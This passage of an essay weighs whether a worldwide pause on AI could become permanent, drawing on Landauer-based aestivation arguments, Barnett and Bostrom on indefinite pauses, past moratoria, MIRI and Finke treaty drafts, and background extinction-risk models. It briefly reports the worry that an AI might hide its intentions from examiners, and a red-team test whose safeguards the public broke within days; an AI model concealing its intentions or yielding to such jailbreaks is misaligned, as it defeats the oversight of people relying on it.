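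The argument rests on Landauer's principle, a result in physics about the cost of erasing information. A computer that erases one bit has to give off an amount of heat of at least

E = k × T × ln 2

where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is a constant of nature. Most steps in a computation can in principle avoid erasing anything, but correcting errors cannot. At a lower temperature, the same energy therefore pays for more computation.

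The coldest natural surroundings are the microwave background, now at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. It will cool as space expands, levelling off near 2.7 × 10^−30 degrees in about 1.4 trillion years. On these figures, a given amount of energy could then support 10^30 times as much computation as it could today. The energy in Earth's mass alone could eventually support more computation than the whole observable universe could now.

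Sandberg and colleagues accept that real machines would do worse. Below about 10^−8 degrees, quantum effects become the main source of errors, so further cooling no longer helps. The universe will reach that temperature in around 270 billion years. A civilisation that began computing then would still gain a factor of about 270 million.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that there is no need to wait. They think the argument rests on the mistaken assumption that waste heat must go into the microwave background. It can go into anything not yet in equilibrium, and the present universe is full of such things.

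Suppose a civilisation has a hot object and a cold one. An ideal engine running between them can power the erasure of bits and put the resulting disorder into the cold object until both objects are at the same temperature. The total number of bits erased depends on how far the objects were from equilibrium at the start, not on the temperature of the sky. This lack of equilibrium, or negentropy, is the fundamental resource, and one unit of it erases one bit no matter when it is used.

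Waiting would begin to pay only after a civilisation had taken control of all the matter it could reach and brought that matter to a single temperature. Then the cold sky would be its last source of negentropy, and patience would be worth a great deal. In Bennett and colleagues' formula, the number of bits it could still erase is proportional to

R − 1 − ln R

where R is the temperature of the matter divided by that of the sky. If R is 2, this comes to 0.31, and if R is 10, it comes to 6.7, or about 22 times as much. A civilisation that used up each small difference as soon as it appeared would gain almost nothing.

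The reply seems right about the universe as it is now. Sandberg and colleagues had noticed that sources of order other than energy could be used to erase bits, but they assumed that somebody would usually have to make them, whereas stars, planets and gas clouds at very different temperatures already exist. Bennett and colleagues admit that their model is crude, since it leaves out the falling density of the microwave background and other effects of expansion. These omissions mostly matter for the very distant future, not for whether aliens have a reason to sleep today.

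This dispute affects the estimated loss from a delay less than one might expect. In both accounts, a civilisation does better by gathering matter early, because galaxies that have moved out of reach can't be used later. They disagree about when to use the matter. If Sandberg and colleagues are right, a civilisation would lose very little by leaving its stars unused for a million years. If Bennett and colleagues are right, each year of uncontrolled burning destroys some negentropy that a civilisation could have used, so the table's column for mass probably understates the loss. Even so, after a million years the stars would still have nearly all of their mass and most of their fuel.

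### Earth's limit comes first

For a civilisation that never leaves Earth, the brightening Sun sets the deadline, killing the plants in 1.35 to 1.87 billion years. Roughly three-quarters of the galaxies reachable today will still be reachable then, and by Ord's equations half will be after about 4 billion years. The last chance to leave the Local Group is roughly 100 times as far away as the end of plant life, and new stars may still be forming long after that.

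The doubts about dark energy therefore matter little to such a civilisation, unless the universe is heading for an unusually early collapse. Doubts about rocks and oceans matter more, because the answers could shift the deadline by several hundred million years. People might also postpone the deadline with technology, for example by blocking some of the sunlight that reaches the planet. But a ban that froze all technology near its present level could rule that out, and might also leave people unable to settle anywhere else.

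Even the shortest recent estimate of how long plants can survive on Earth is about 4,500 times the roughly 300,000 years our species has existed. The physical time limit alone would make a ban permanent only if people survived on Earth without advanced AI for more than a billion years.

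## Could a pause on AI become permanent?

The worry is that governments could pause AI for a few years and then keep extending the pause until people no longer want to lift it, even though hardly anyone who proposes a pause wants it to last a billion years. For the pause to become permanent, governments would first have to hold AI back for decades, and the pause would then have to last many thousands or millions of years more. Almost all of the available evidence concerns the first few decades.

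### Three routes to a pause with no end date

The EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* collects posts from September 2023 in which a group of writers argued over whether to pause AI. In one of these posts, *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett (2023) described three ways a pause could become indefinite.

Governments could write a permanent pause into law if people came to fear AI as they now fear human cloning. They could also declare a temporary pause and later extend it. Barnett gives the example of Germany, which suspended some of its nuclear power for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and later abandoned nuclear power altogether. Or governments could leave AI legal but regulate it so strictly that nobody could build it. Nuclear plants are legal in the United States, but nuclear capacity there has hardly grown since 1990. Barnett partly blames agencies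 that could keep tightening the rules without any obvious limit.

Barnett put the chance of an indefinite pause at between 10% and 50%. He defined such a pause as legal restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed, predictable expiry date, so it need not be permanent. For example, an open-ended restriction that delayed the spread from 2035 to 2046 would count. At the rates in the previous section, a delay of 11 years puts about 2 in a billion of the reachable galaxies out of reach.

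Barnett treated a permanent pause as a separate and more remote danger. A strong world regime might last for centuries, until its citizens saw the lack of technological progress as natural and desirable. Some other disaster might then kill everyone. He did not consider this "particularly plausible", but thought it worth mentioning.

### Why people might keep extending it

Barnett expects a temporary pause to continue by default, mainly because nobody knows how to prove that a new AI system is safe. An AI might hide its intentions even from people who examine it closely. If the law required proof, he doubts companies could provide it within decades, or perhaps even centuries. A commenter on his essay called for restrictions on any system that isn't "pretty rigorously provably safe, forever". This rule would allow AI that is proven safe, but it would amount to a permanent ban if such proof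 is impossible.

A long pause might also make restarting more frightening. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945, so after a ten-year pause the same budget could buy 10 to 32 times as much. Developers could then train much more powerful systems almost immediately. Governments that foresaw this jump might hesitate to lift the pause, and the jump would grow as they waited. By then, people who feared for their jobs or liked things as they were might also be defending the pause for reasons unrelated to safety.

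Bostrom suggests that plain procrastination could have the same effect. He gives the example of a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water. A steady preference for the present would explain this only if the swimmer discounted the future by something like 50% a minute. People might likewise think "not today" each time the date for launching superintelligence arrived.

Delays could also repeat even if nobody changed their mind. Suppose the people in charge are always about 45, and each group would prefer, for its own sake, to wait 30 years for safer AI. In 2030 they choose 2060. When 2060 comes, they are 75 and want AI soon, but a new group of 45-year-olds is in charge and chooses 2090. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this where several actors could build AI. He worries more about a single dominant actor, or an international body with broad discretion over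 timing.

This mechanism seems to work only if safety research stalls. If each group inherited a better understanding of how to build AI safely, it would have less reason to wait than the group before it, and eventually one would go ahead. So endless postponement is most likely if safety remains both unsolved and impossible to measure, which is also when Barnett's standard of proof would prolong a pause most.

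### What would bring different pauses to an end

Bostrom compares three kinds of pause, which differ a great deal in how likely they are to last.

| Kind of pause | What would end it | Risk that it never ends |
|---|---|---|
| A leading company uses up its lead over competitors | A competitor catches up | Low |
| One government imposes a moratorium | The government lifts it | Higher, especially if it followed a mass movement against AI |
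| Countries agree on a worldwide prohibition | The members lift it, or it breaks down | Highest, if enforcement is tight everywhere |

In the second case, he thinks how easily the moratorium could be lifted depends on how it began. Officials who adopt it as a practical measure can drop it when circumstances change. Lifting it would be much harder if a political movement had made the idea of superintelligence shameful, even if the original danger had gone.

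A company that stops training on its own can't pause for long without losing its lead, which Bostrom puts at a few months for the current leaders. It can also restart whenever its managers decide to, without a treaty, foreign inspectors or the consent of a rival power. How quickly a company resumes work is therefore weak evidence of how quickly governments would lift a worldwide ban.

Companies' support for slowing down is a little more informative, but they are also wary of acting alone. At the 2026 World Economic Forum, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). Leaders who want to slow down but keep going because others do would presumably restart quickly once a ban ended.

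### What happened to earlier moratoria

Barnett divides past moratoria into those that soon ended and those that became indefinite bans. His examples involve very different technologies, and some ended in ways that complicate the comparison with AI.

| What was halted | How long it lasted | What ended it or kept it going |
|---|---|---|
| Some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, from July 1974 | About seven months | Scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules |
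| US funding for some "gain-of-function" research, which can make viruses more dangerous, from October 2014 | Just over three years | The government adopted a procedure for reviewing risky projects |
| Nuclear tests, from November 1958 | Just under three years | The Soviet Union resumed testing, but a treaty in 1963 banned all tests except those underground |
| Human reproductive cloning, in many countries since the late 1990s | Still in force | Moral opposition is strong and few people want it |
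| Part of German nuclear power, from March 2011 | Planned for three months | Parliament voted to phase out nuclear power, and the last reactors closed in April 2023 |

The two biological moratoria ended once there were rules under which work could continue. In both cases, researchers wanted to resume their experiments and had the standing to say so. AI companies would have at least as strong a motive to resume and far more money at stake, so they would form a powerful lobby for ending a pause, which makes a permanent pause less likely.

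Nuclear testing fits less neatly into Barnett's second group, because the original moratorium collapsed two years before the treaty. The treaty has lasted partly because it let the nuclear powers keep developing weapons by testing them underground. A ban on all routes to superintelligence would offer no such alternative.

The restrictions on human cloning come closest to a lasting worldwide ban, and they have held without much surveillance. Restrictions on editing the genes of human embryos have also survived at least one serious breach. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. But a country loses very little by giving up human cloning. If Barnett is right that AI could make a country richer than the rest of the world combined, countries would be far more tempted to break a ban on it.

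Germany went from a three-month measure to abandoning nuclear power, though its parliament had already planned to phase it out before the accident. The decision bound only Germany, so engineers elsewhere kept building reactors, and a future German government could buy them. None of these precedents involves a worldwide ban that lasted long despite the huge economic and military gains from breaking it, and the oldest is less than 70 years old.

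Arms-control treaties may offer a better comparison, because they restrain countries that distrust each other. Finke reviewed eight international agreements, mostly on weapons and the environment. None contains criteria for ending the agreement as a whole once it has achieved its purpose. They mainly set out how a member can leave if it no longer wants to be bound.

Countries do leave arms control treaties. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union had no end date, but the United States withdrew in 2002, after 30 years. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, ended after several countries had broken its rules or its spirit and Japan gave notice that it was leaving. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 to pursue nuclear weapons, and sanctions did not stop it.

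A treaty can also remain in force without stopping the technology it bans. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no expiry date and no country has ever withdrawn from it, yet Boris Yeltsin admitted that Moscow had violated it. An AI treaty that followed this pattern might still be in force long after somebody had secretly built advanced AI.

### Why a ban might wear away

Barnett compares AI with tax havens. Most governments would like to prevent tax havens, but these persist because any country can attract capital from the rest by setting a low tax rate. He expects the gains from developing AI to be much larger, which would give countries a stronger incentive to break a pause.

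The gaps between countries are also small. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up. A long pause therefore requires nearly every country to join, or the members to restrain the countries that stay out.

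Technical progress makes enforcement harder even if no government cheats. Barnett imagines an international ban on computer hardware that raises its cost by 1,000%, to 11 times the previous level. If the price then halved every two to three years, it would return to its original level after about three and a half halvings, or seven to ten years.

Better algorithms could undo a ban faster. A draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would prohibit training an AI with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for training runs above 10^22. But they cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 after 4.2 years, because 3^4.2 is about 100, and training it would then no longer require approval.

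The draft also allows people to keep up to 16 advanced AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings. These chips would need roughly two years to perform 10^24 operations and about a week to perform 10^22. So if algorithms kept improving at the same rate, a breach that takes two years today would take a week by the early 2030s. After another two and a half years, a single chip could do the work of all 16.

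Some advances come in jumps, which would give inspectors little warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that alone the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, cut the number of operations needed by a factor of 7.2. That is nearly two years of average progress. A different approach to AI might need so much less computing power that the limits on chips would be useless.

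This is why their draft bans much of the relevant research as well as large training runs. They think few people have the necessary skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands, and that interviews, intelligence work and whistleblower protections could show whether those people were obeying the rules. If this worked, algorithms would improve much more slowly and the calculations above would no longer apply. Barnett doubts this could work for long, because progress on algorithms comes mostly from small experiments and ideas that people share freely.

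Bostrom's technological completion conjecture holds that, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If that is true, a ban on AI alone would eventually fail as long as the rest of science continued. Neuroscientists would learn more about how brains produce intelligence and engineers would build better computers for other purposes, so advanced AI would become easier to build with each generation.

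The conjecture is unproven and gives no dates, so even six thousand years of successful restraint wouldn't refute it. It is also compatible with the permanent stagnation that Bostrom fears, since a regime could stop AI forever by ending nearly all technological development. Such a regime would have to suppress far more than AI research, and people living under it would give up far more than they would under a pause on AI alone.

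### Would a lasting ban need a police state?

Barnett concludes that a pause of more than a few decades might be possible only under a global police state, though he is uncertain about this. He thinks the habits formed under such a regime could outlive it. East and West Germany had similar political cultures before their division, he says, but people in the east still voted differently decades after reunification. A world that lifted its ban on AI could likewise remain distrustful and authoritarian.

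A regime powerful enough to stop AI everywhere could also stop people from campaigning to lift the ban, which would make a permanent pause more likely. But most countries would first have to accept that regime. One reader who replied to Barnett thought they almost certainly wouldn't, because people and states would rather give up the pause than live under totalitarianism. Barnett answered that about a quarter of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies, and that modern governments have grown greatly in size and scope.

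In October 2023, the researcher Jeffrey Heninger responded to the debate with *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*. Barnett's own examples lend some support to the claim in that title. American regulators held nuclear power roughly level for three decades, and many countries have banned cloning, all without creating a police state. Ordinary institutions can hold a technology back for a long time when its benefits are modest or alternatives exist.

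Whether a pause on AI could become permanent depends mostly on how fast the cost of building AI falls. As long as frontier AI needs thousands of specialised chips from a few manufacturers, inspectors can monitor large data centres and leave everyone else alone. If an ordinary computer were enough, they would have to monitor everyone. A muddled ban could therefore delay AI for decades and then break down, in which case the loss would not be permanent.

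### Do current proposals provide for reopening?

The best-known recent call for a ban is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. Scher and colleagues report that tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and others signed it. The signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence, at least until scientists broadly agree that developers will keep it safe and under control, and until the public firmly supports going ahead.

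The ban is conditional, but its conditions are only minimum requirements for lifting it. The statement names no body to judge whether they have been met, and it does not commit anyone to lifting the ban once they are. Scientists might agree that superintelligence had become safe while the public still rejected it. Someone who wants democratic consent for such a large change may welcome this, but the ban could then remain in place after the danger had passed.

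Under the agreement described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members could not develop superintelligence or allow anyone under their jurisdiction to work towards it. They would also have to help with, or at least not obstruct, "reasonable measures" against countries outside the agreement. The agreement's purpose is to reduce the risk of human extinction from superintelligence.

In the report that accompanies the draft, Scher and colleagues say they want the halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest several possible conditions for lifting it:

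- Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI pursue the goals people intend, have a record of success going back years.
- Experts agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.
- A cautious development project is under way, with monitoring from around the world.

They also describe six possible stages of international cooperation. In the fifth, the world works on the problems preventing safe superintelligence, and in the sixth it builds it. This fits MIRI's wish to see superintelligence built eventually, but the draft agreement does not require development to resume. The agreement would last indefinitely, with a review conference every three years. Amendments would need consensus among the members of an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, so either country could block changes to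 the main restrictions.

Leaving would also be difficult. A country would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, remove or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Other members could still use sanctions, sabotage or even military force if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues mention optional additions that would bind countries more tightly. One would let each power shut down the other's chips remotely. Another would make new chips run only with continuing approval from several countries. If those countries stopped cooperating, the chips would stop working, so a political breakdown would no longer automatically allow AI development to resume.

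Yudkowsky and Soares offer an earlier version of the treaty on the website of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In its preamble, the parties commit to preventing superintelligence "under present conditions", which leaves room to allow it if conditions change. But Article XV also gives the treaty unlimited duration, with similar rules on withdrawal. Like most arms-control treaties, it sets out how a member can leave but doesn't specify what would end the treaty for everyone.

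Finke recommends reversing the default, so that the agreement ends after five years unless the parties have accepted conditions for relaxing it. A new organisation would spend that time working out the conditions, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties still could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. He would also let a country leave with four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a large AI data centre has taken about that long. With a longer notice period, a rival outside the agreement could overtake members while they waited to leave.

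Disagreement tends to end the restrictions under Finke's plan and to preserve them under MIRI's. People who think premature superintelligence would probably kill everyone have good reason to prefer MIRI's default, while those more worried about permanent stagnation would prefer Finke's. An agreement could also combine the two, for example by keeping the ban in force during a dispute but requiring a new vote every few years, at which those who want to continue the ban would have to justify it.

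Good conditions for ending a pause are hard to write under either plan. Finke describes a test in which well-paid testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful content. None of them succeeded on all ten test cases, but when the developers opened the system to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that ended the pause once a system passed the first test might have ended it too early, while one that required a system nobody could break might never have ended it.

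Finke also expects interested parties to manipulate the process. AI companies would try to meet the letter of the conditions without making their systems safe. If the treaty required a period without harmful incidents, people who wanted to keep the ban could stage them. If reopening depended on a joint international project that a particular country had to join, that country could delay everyone else by refusing to join.

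Even a treaty with no exit clause can legally end. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, members can end any treaty if they all consent. In rare cases, a country can also leave because of an unforeseen, fundamental change in circumstances. Finke thinks this might apply if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members had.

A few people do want to rule out some kinds of AI permanently. Finke cites the physicist Anthony Aguirre as someone who thinks humanity should never develop certain levels of AI capability. An agreement based on that view would have no conditions for relaxing its limits. Even then, it could bind future generations only as long as they kept enforcing it, and they might not share its signatories' views.

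### From decades to forever

A ban would have to be extraordinarily stable to last long enough to close off the future. Suppose the chance of its ending is the same every year. To have an even chance of lasting a century, the ban must have a yearly chance of ending of about 0.7% or less. For a million years, a delay that would still put very few galaxies out of reach, the yearly chance must be no more than about one in 1.4 million. For a billion years, it must be no more than one in 1.4 billion.

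Old institutions may be more stable than new ones, so assuming a constant yearly chance of ending could underestimate how long the ban would last. Under an invented rule where the yearly chance is instead one divided by the ban's age in years, the chance is about 3% after 30 years, 0.3% after 300 and 0.03% after 3,000. A ban that has already lasted 30 years would then have a 3 in 100,000 chance of reaching a million years and a 3 in 100 million chance of reaching a billion.

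*Bostrom Goes Unheard* puts the chance of holding off indefinitely at 1% to 10%, a far higher estimate that is defensible only if one thinks lock-in is fairly likely. No existing treaty or national ban comes close to showing that lock-in can happen, although none has operated alongside the kind of worldwide surveillance that Bostrom fears.

A much shorter pause could become permanent in another way. If some other disaster wiped out humanity in the pause's fiftieth year, nobody would be left to lift it.

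## What could end the chance while AI is withheld?

A ban on AI would close off the future if it outlasted humanity, even if it lasted far less than a billion years. The ban is much more likely to outlast humanity if people face serious dangers while it is in place.

### Background risk and transition risk

Some dangers build up with time. As long as several countries keep nuclear weapons ready to launch, each year brings some chance of nuclear war, so waiting twenty years is about twice as risky as waiting ten. This is called background risk. Transition risk is the danger of a one-time change from one condition to another, and the standard example is launching superintelligence. The danger of the launch depends on what people have learned by then and how carefully they proceed. The length of the wait matters only if it affects these. Bostrom drew this distinction in 2014, calling the two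 kinds "state risk" and "step risk" respectively.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the distinction to AI itself. In this model, an AI system already in use can cause a catastrophe in any month, and training a stronger one carries a separate risk that depends on how far it goes beyond the old one. A pause in training removes the risk from new systems while it lasts, but existing systems stay dangerous. Slowing training without pausing it spreads the same advance over more months, which adds background risk unless people use the time for safety research.

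A worldwide ban postpones the risk of the transition to advanced AI, perhaps forever, while background risks continue. If humanity faces a constant risk of unrecoverable catastrophe, at a rate of h per year, its chance of getting through t years without one is e^(−h × t). Waiting is therefore safe only if h is very low or the wait is short.

### How dangerous is a year without AI?

The evidence about natural dangers is fairly good. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimate limits on the yearly risk of extinction from the fact that our species has survived for at least 200,000 years. They didn't add up the risks from asteroids, volcanoes and so on, because a list like that might leave something out. If the yearly risk had been 1 in 14,000 throughout, the chance of surviving that long would have been one in a million, so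 they treat any higher rate as practically ruled out. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten, so the true rate is probably lower than that too. If we count from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the one-in-ten bound falls to 1 in 870,000.

This calculation may be biased, because only people whose ancestors survived could do it, however dangerous the past was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by supposing that early humans had to pass some further step, such as developing language or science, before they could study their own history. If extinction had been very likely, the few species that passed the step would mostly have done so early and would look back on a short history, whereas ours is long. In the simplest version of the model, correcting for this bias raises the 1-in-14,000 bound by at most about 20%. The correction is large only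 if humans were very unlikely to pass the step early, which seems implausible because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

The bounds cover only dangers that have stayed the same or declined over that period, so they don't apply to nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, which our ancestors never faced. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that if one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk that year was more than four times their highest bound.

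Human-made dangers have no comparable track record, so estimates of their risk rest on judgment. The best-known estimates come from Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 6 and the risk from AI at 1 in 10 (AlterNet, *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance*, 2020). He put the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, compared with 1 in 10,000 for natural ones (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, 2020).

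If the risk from AI is independent of the other risks, humanity's chance of surviving everything except AI is (5/6) / (9/10), or 25/27. The remaining risk is 7.4% per century, or a little under 0.08% a year. Subtracting AI's 1 in 10 from the total of 1 in 6 gives a similar figure, 6.7% per century.

The economist Nicholas Stern used a slightly higher figure, 0.1% a year, in his 2007 review of climate change. But *Extinction risk and longtermism* cites another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, who suggests Stern's figure is at least ten times too high. The table shows what these rates imply if they stay constant.

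| Basis for the rate | Yearly chance of the end | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years | Over 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural causes, bound from the genus *Homo* | 1 in 870,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Natural causes, highest bound | 1 in 14,000 | 0.7% | 7% | 51% |
| Ng's correction of Stern | at most 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| Ord's judgments without AI | 0.08% | 8% | 55% | 99.97% |
| Stern | 0.1% | 10% | 63% | 99.995% |

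On Ord's numbers, humanity has slightly less than an even chance of surviving a thousand-year ban, which fits Bostrom's doubt that civilisation would stay on track for that long. Waiting a century would make about 2 in 100 million of the reachable galaxies unreachable. The background risk over the same century is about four million times as large, and even on Ng's lower figure it is about half a million times as large.

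However, *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that his numbers are only meant to show the right order of magnitude. He was also estimating risks for a single century, in which people would presumably keep developing AI. A ban might lower some of the other risks, for instance if AI would have helped terrorists design a virus, or raise them if AI would have helped doctors stop one. His total also includes the risk of a dystopia from which humanity can't escape, so part of the 0.08% covers futures in which humanity survives.

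### Which comes first, reopening or the end?

Background risk matters only as long as the ban lasts, so the two have to go into the same calculation. Suppose that in each year of a ban there is a constant chance r that it ends and AI development reopens, and a constant chance h that humanity comes to an unrecoverable end. The chance that neither has happened after t years is e^(−(r + h) × t). Multiplying this by r and adding up over all future years gives the probability that the chance to build AI ever returns:

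P = r / (r + h)

The result no longer depends on the length of the ban, only on the ratio of r to h. If r and h are equal, the chances are even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use a formula of the same form for the chance that early humans develop science before they die out.

The values of r below are invented, and the three values of h are illustrations too, though the middle one follows Ord's judgments.

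| Yearly chance of reopening | h = 0.01% | h = 0.08% | h = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 93% | 83% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 56% | 33% |
| 0.01% | 50% | 11% | 5% |

If r, the yearly chance that a ban ends, were 1%, the ban would last about a century on average, and the opportunity to build AI would probably still return. If r were 0.01%, the opportunity probably wouldn't return unless the background risk were very low.

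This could happen even if the ban were far from eternal. If h is 0.08%, a ban that has an even chance of lasting about 870 years also has an even chance of being permanent. The previous section's estimate of one chance in 1.4 billion a year assumed that humanity would be around for a billion years to end the ban. There is no historical evidence that a worldwide ban could last 870 years either, but some religions and dynasties have lasted that long.

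Nobody knows r, and this uncertainty makes a large difference to the chance of ever reopening. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the ban leads to complete lock-in, so that r is zero, and a 90% chance that r is 1%, in which case the chance of reopening is 93%. The overall chance of reopening is then 0.9 × 93%, or about 83%. Lock-in accounts for ten percentage points of the 17% chance that the opportunity to build AI never returns. Eliminating every background risk would raise the chance of reopening only to 90%, whereas ruling out lock-in would raise it to 93%.

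A small chance of a ban that never ends matters much more than a small reduction in the average chance of ending it. Averaging r before applying the formula can easily hide this. The average r in this example is 0.9%, and putting that into the formula gives 92%, which halves the apparent danger.

Lock-in matters more than background risk as long as its probability is above about 7%. If that probability were only 1%, background risk would account for most of the loss with h at 0.08%, but the two would matter equally with h at 0.01%.

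The longer a ban held, the more reason people would have to suspect lock-in, because many of the weaker bans would have ended by then. In the example, a ban still in force after 100 years has a 23% chance of being locked in, and one still in force after 300 years has a 69% chance. So a ban could become much more worrying over time even if nothing about it had changed.

The formula treats r and h as separate, but one regime could change both. A world government with total surveillance might stop people from building AI and also stop them from fighting nuclear wars or releasing viruses. If it cut r from 1% to 0.01% and h from 0.08% to 0.008%, the chance of ever reopening would fall from 93% to 56%. If it cut r by the same amount but left h at 0.08%, the chance would fall to 11%.

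A disaster can also end a ban. If civilisation collapsed, the inspectors, courts and satellites that enforced the ban would probably be lost too, and people who later rebuilt might be free to try again. Such a collapse therefore counts partly towards r. If r is 0.01% and h is 0.08%, the chance of ever reopening is 11%. Adding a 0.1% yearly chance of a recoverable collapse would raise it to 58% if every such collapse eventually led to reopening, or to 32% if only half did. Anyone who thinks a ban could last for thousands of years should take this into account, though it seems grim to count on it.

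### Endings that take centuries

Humanity could also lose the chance to build AI gradually, because there were fewer and fewer people to make discoveries.

In many economic models, long-run growth comes from new ideas that people discover. These models usually assume a constant or growing population. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, asks what happens if fertility in every country stays below two children per woman, as it already is in rich countries. Living standards then stop rising while the population shrinks towards zero. Even a society that wants the best policy can get trapped in this outcome if it acts too late. Jones calls this future an "empty planet" and the alternative an "expanding cosmos", as reported in SIEPR's *A shrinking global population could slow technological progress*.

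Knowledge might stop growing if the number of researchers keeps falling. Suppose it falls by 1% a year and each researcher finds ideas at the same rate as today. Some research would continue forever, but the total would equal only 100 years of research at today's rate.

The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar argument in *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*. He thinks the rate of innovation is roughly proportional to the size of the economy, so an economy that has shrunk to a tenth of its peak would innovate at no more than a tenth of its peak rate. He concludes that innovation "grinds to a halt". One reader of his blog objected that it would only slow down. The reader is right about the rate in any given year, but total future innovation would still be limited if the decline never stopped.

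Hanson has also calculated how long humanity might last, and *Declining fertility rates* (2023) quotes his figures. If the population peaked at ten billion and women then averaged one child each, every generation would be half the size of the one before, and humanity would die out in 830 years. At 1.4 children, roughly the present average in rich countries, it would take 1,660 years. Hanson thinks extinction is unlikely. The calculation assumes that no group keeps having large families for dozens of generations. If 1% of people averaged three children, the rest averaged 1.4, and the children followed their parents' example, the larger families would make up half of humanity within about 150 years.

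A temporary population decline could matter more. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, Hanson expects innovation to stop until well after fertility recovers, which could take many centuries, unless somebody builds cheap human-level AI before the decline has gone too far. Machines could do the work of the missing people, but a ban on AI would rule that out.

This danger matters little for a pause of a few decades. The economist Dean Spears told the podcast Clearer Thinking that the United Nations expects the world's population to peak in 2084. Hanson expects the peak in about thirty years, but even then the decline would take generations to become severe. The danger would be greater after two centuries of decline. The smaller population might still be able to build AI if the ban had begun when researchers were already close, since even 100 more years' worth of research could easily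 be enough. It would have more trouble if it had also lost the factories that make advanced chips.

The economist Sam Kortum (2022), discussing *The End of Economic Growth?* at the Hoover Institution, questioned how bad an emptying planet would be. He imagined the last million people on Earth and wasn't sure he cared that they would be only 2.7 times richer than us. But the end of growth could change what people want as well as what they can do. Hanson points out that people naturally resist change, so a culture of innovation might be hard to restart after a long interruption. A society that had lost interest in inventing things could leave AI unbuilt even if nobody enforced a ban.

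A loss of interest could therefore make a ban permanent without any police state. Suppose the annual chance of reopening, r, starts at 1% and falls by 1% of its value each year. The chance that the ban never ends is then 37% with no background risk, and 40% if the background risk, h, is 0.08% a year. With the same h and r constant at 1%, it was 7%.

A regime could also cause the same result on purpose. *AI acceleration* describes what Ord calls a "world in chains", ruled by a global totalitarian government much like those Bostrom and Barnett imagine. In the formula, r would then be close to zero, which would harm the long-run future more than a fairly high h would.

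### Would AI bring the danger to an end?

Background risk counts in favour of eventually building AI only if AI, or the progress it brings, would reduce that risk. Otherwise, people would face the same yearly danger with AI as without it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give an economic reason to think that progress could make humanity safer. In their simplest model, the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. Humanity can survive indefinitely only if the risks of all future years add up to a finite amount, so the yearly risk has to fall towards zero. If technology stops advancing, the yearly risk stays constant and a catastrophe is certain eventually. A catastrophe would also be certain in a world that kept falling back to the technology of 1924, because even if the risk in 1924 was low, people would have to live through the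 nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century repeatedly.

If the yearly risk never falls towards zero, humanity is doomed in this model however fast progress is. If the risk does fall, faster progress helps because people spend less time at each dangerous level.

But why should it fall? Trammell and Aschenbrenner suppose that new technology makes catastrophe more likely and that people can lower the risk by giving up some consumption, for example by banning dangerous products or paying for pandemic detection. The risk in a given year is then

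δ = c × A^α × x^β

A is the level of technology, x is the share of possible consumption that people enjoy, and c, α and β are positive constants. A poor society has good reason to keep x at 1, because it badly needs the goods. As it gets richer, extra goods matter less to it and its future is worth more, so it gives up more consumption for safety. If β is greater than α and the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough, the risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve.

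In one example, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set today's risk of a human-made catastrophe at 0.1% a year and find that humanity has about a 65% chance of avoiding one forever. Jumping forward by ten years would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The total future risk in the example equals about 430 years at today's level. If technology froze for 430 years and then resumed advancing, humanity would face that total twice, and its chance of survival would fall from 65% to 42%.

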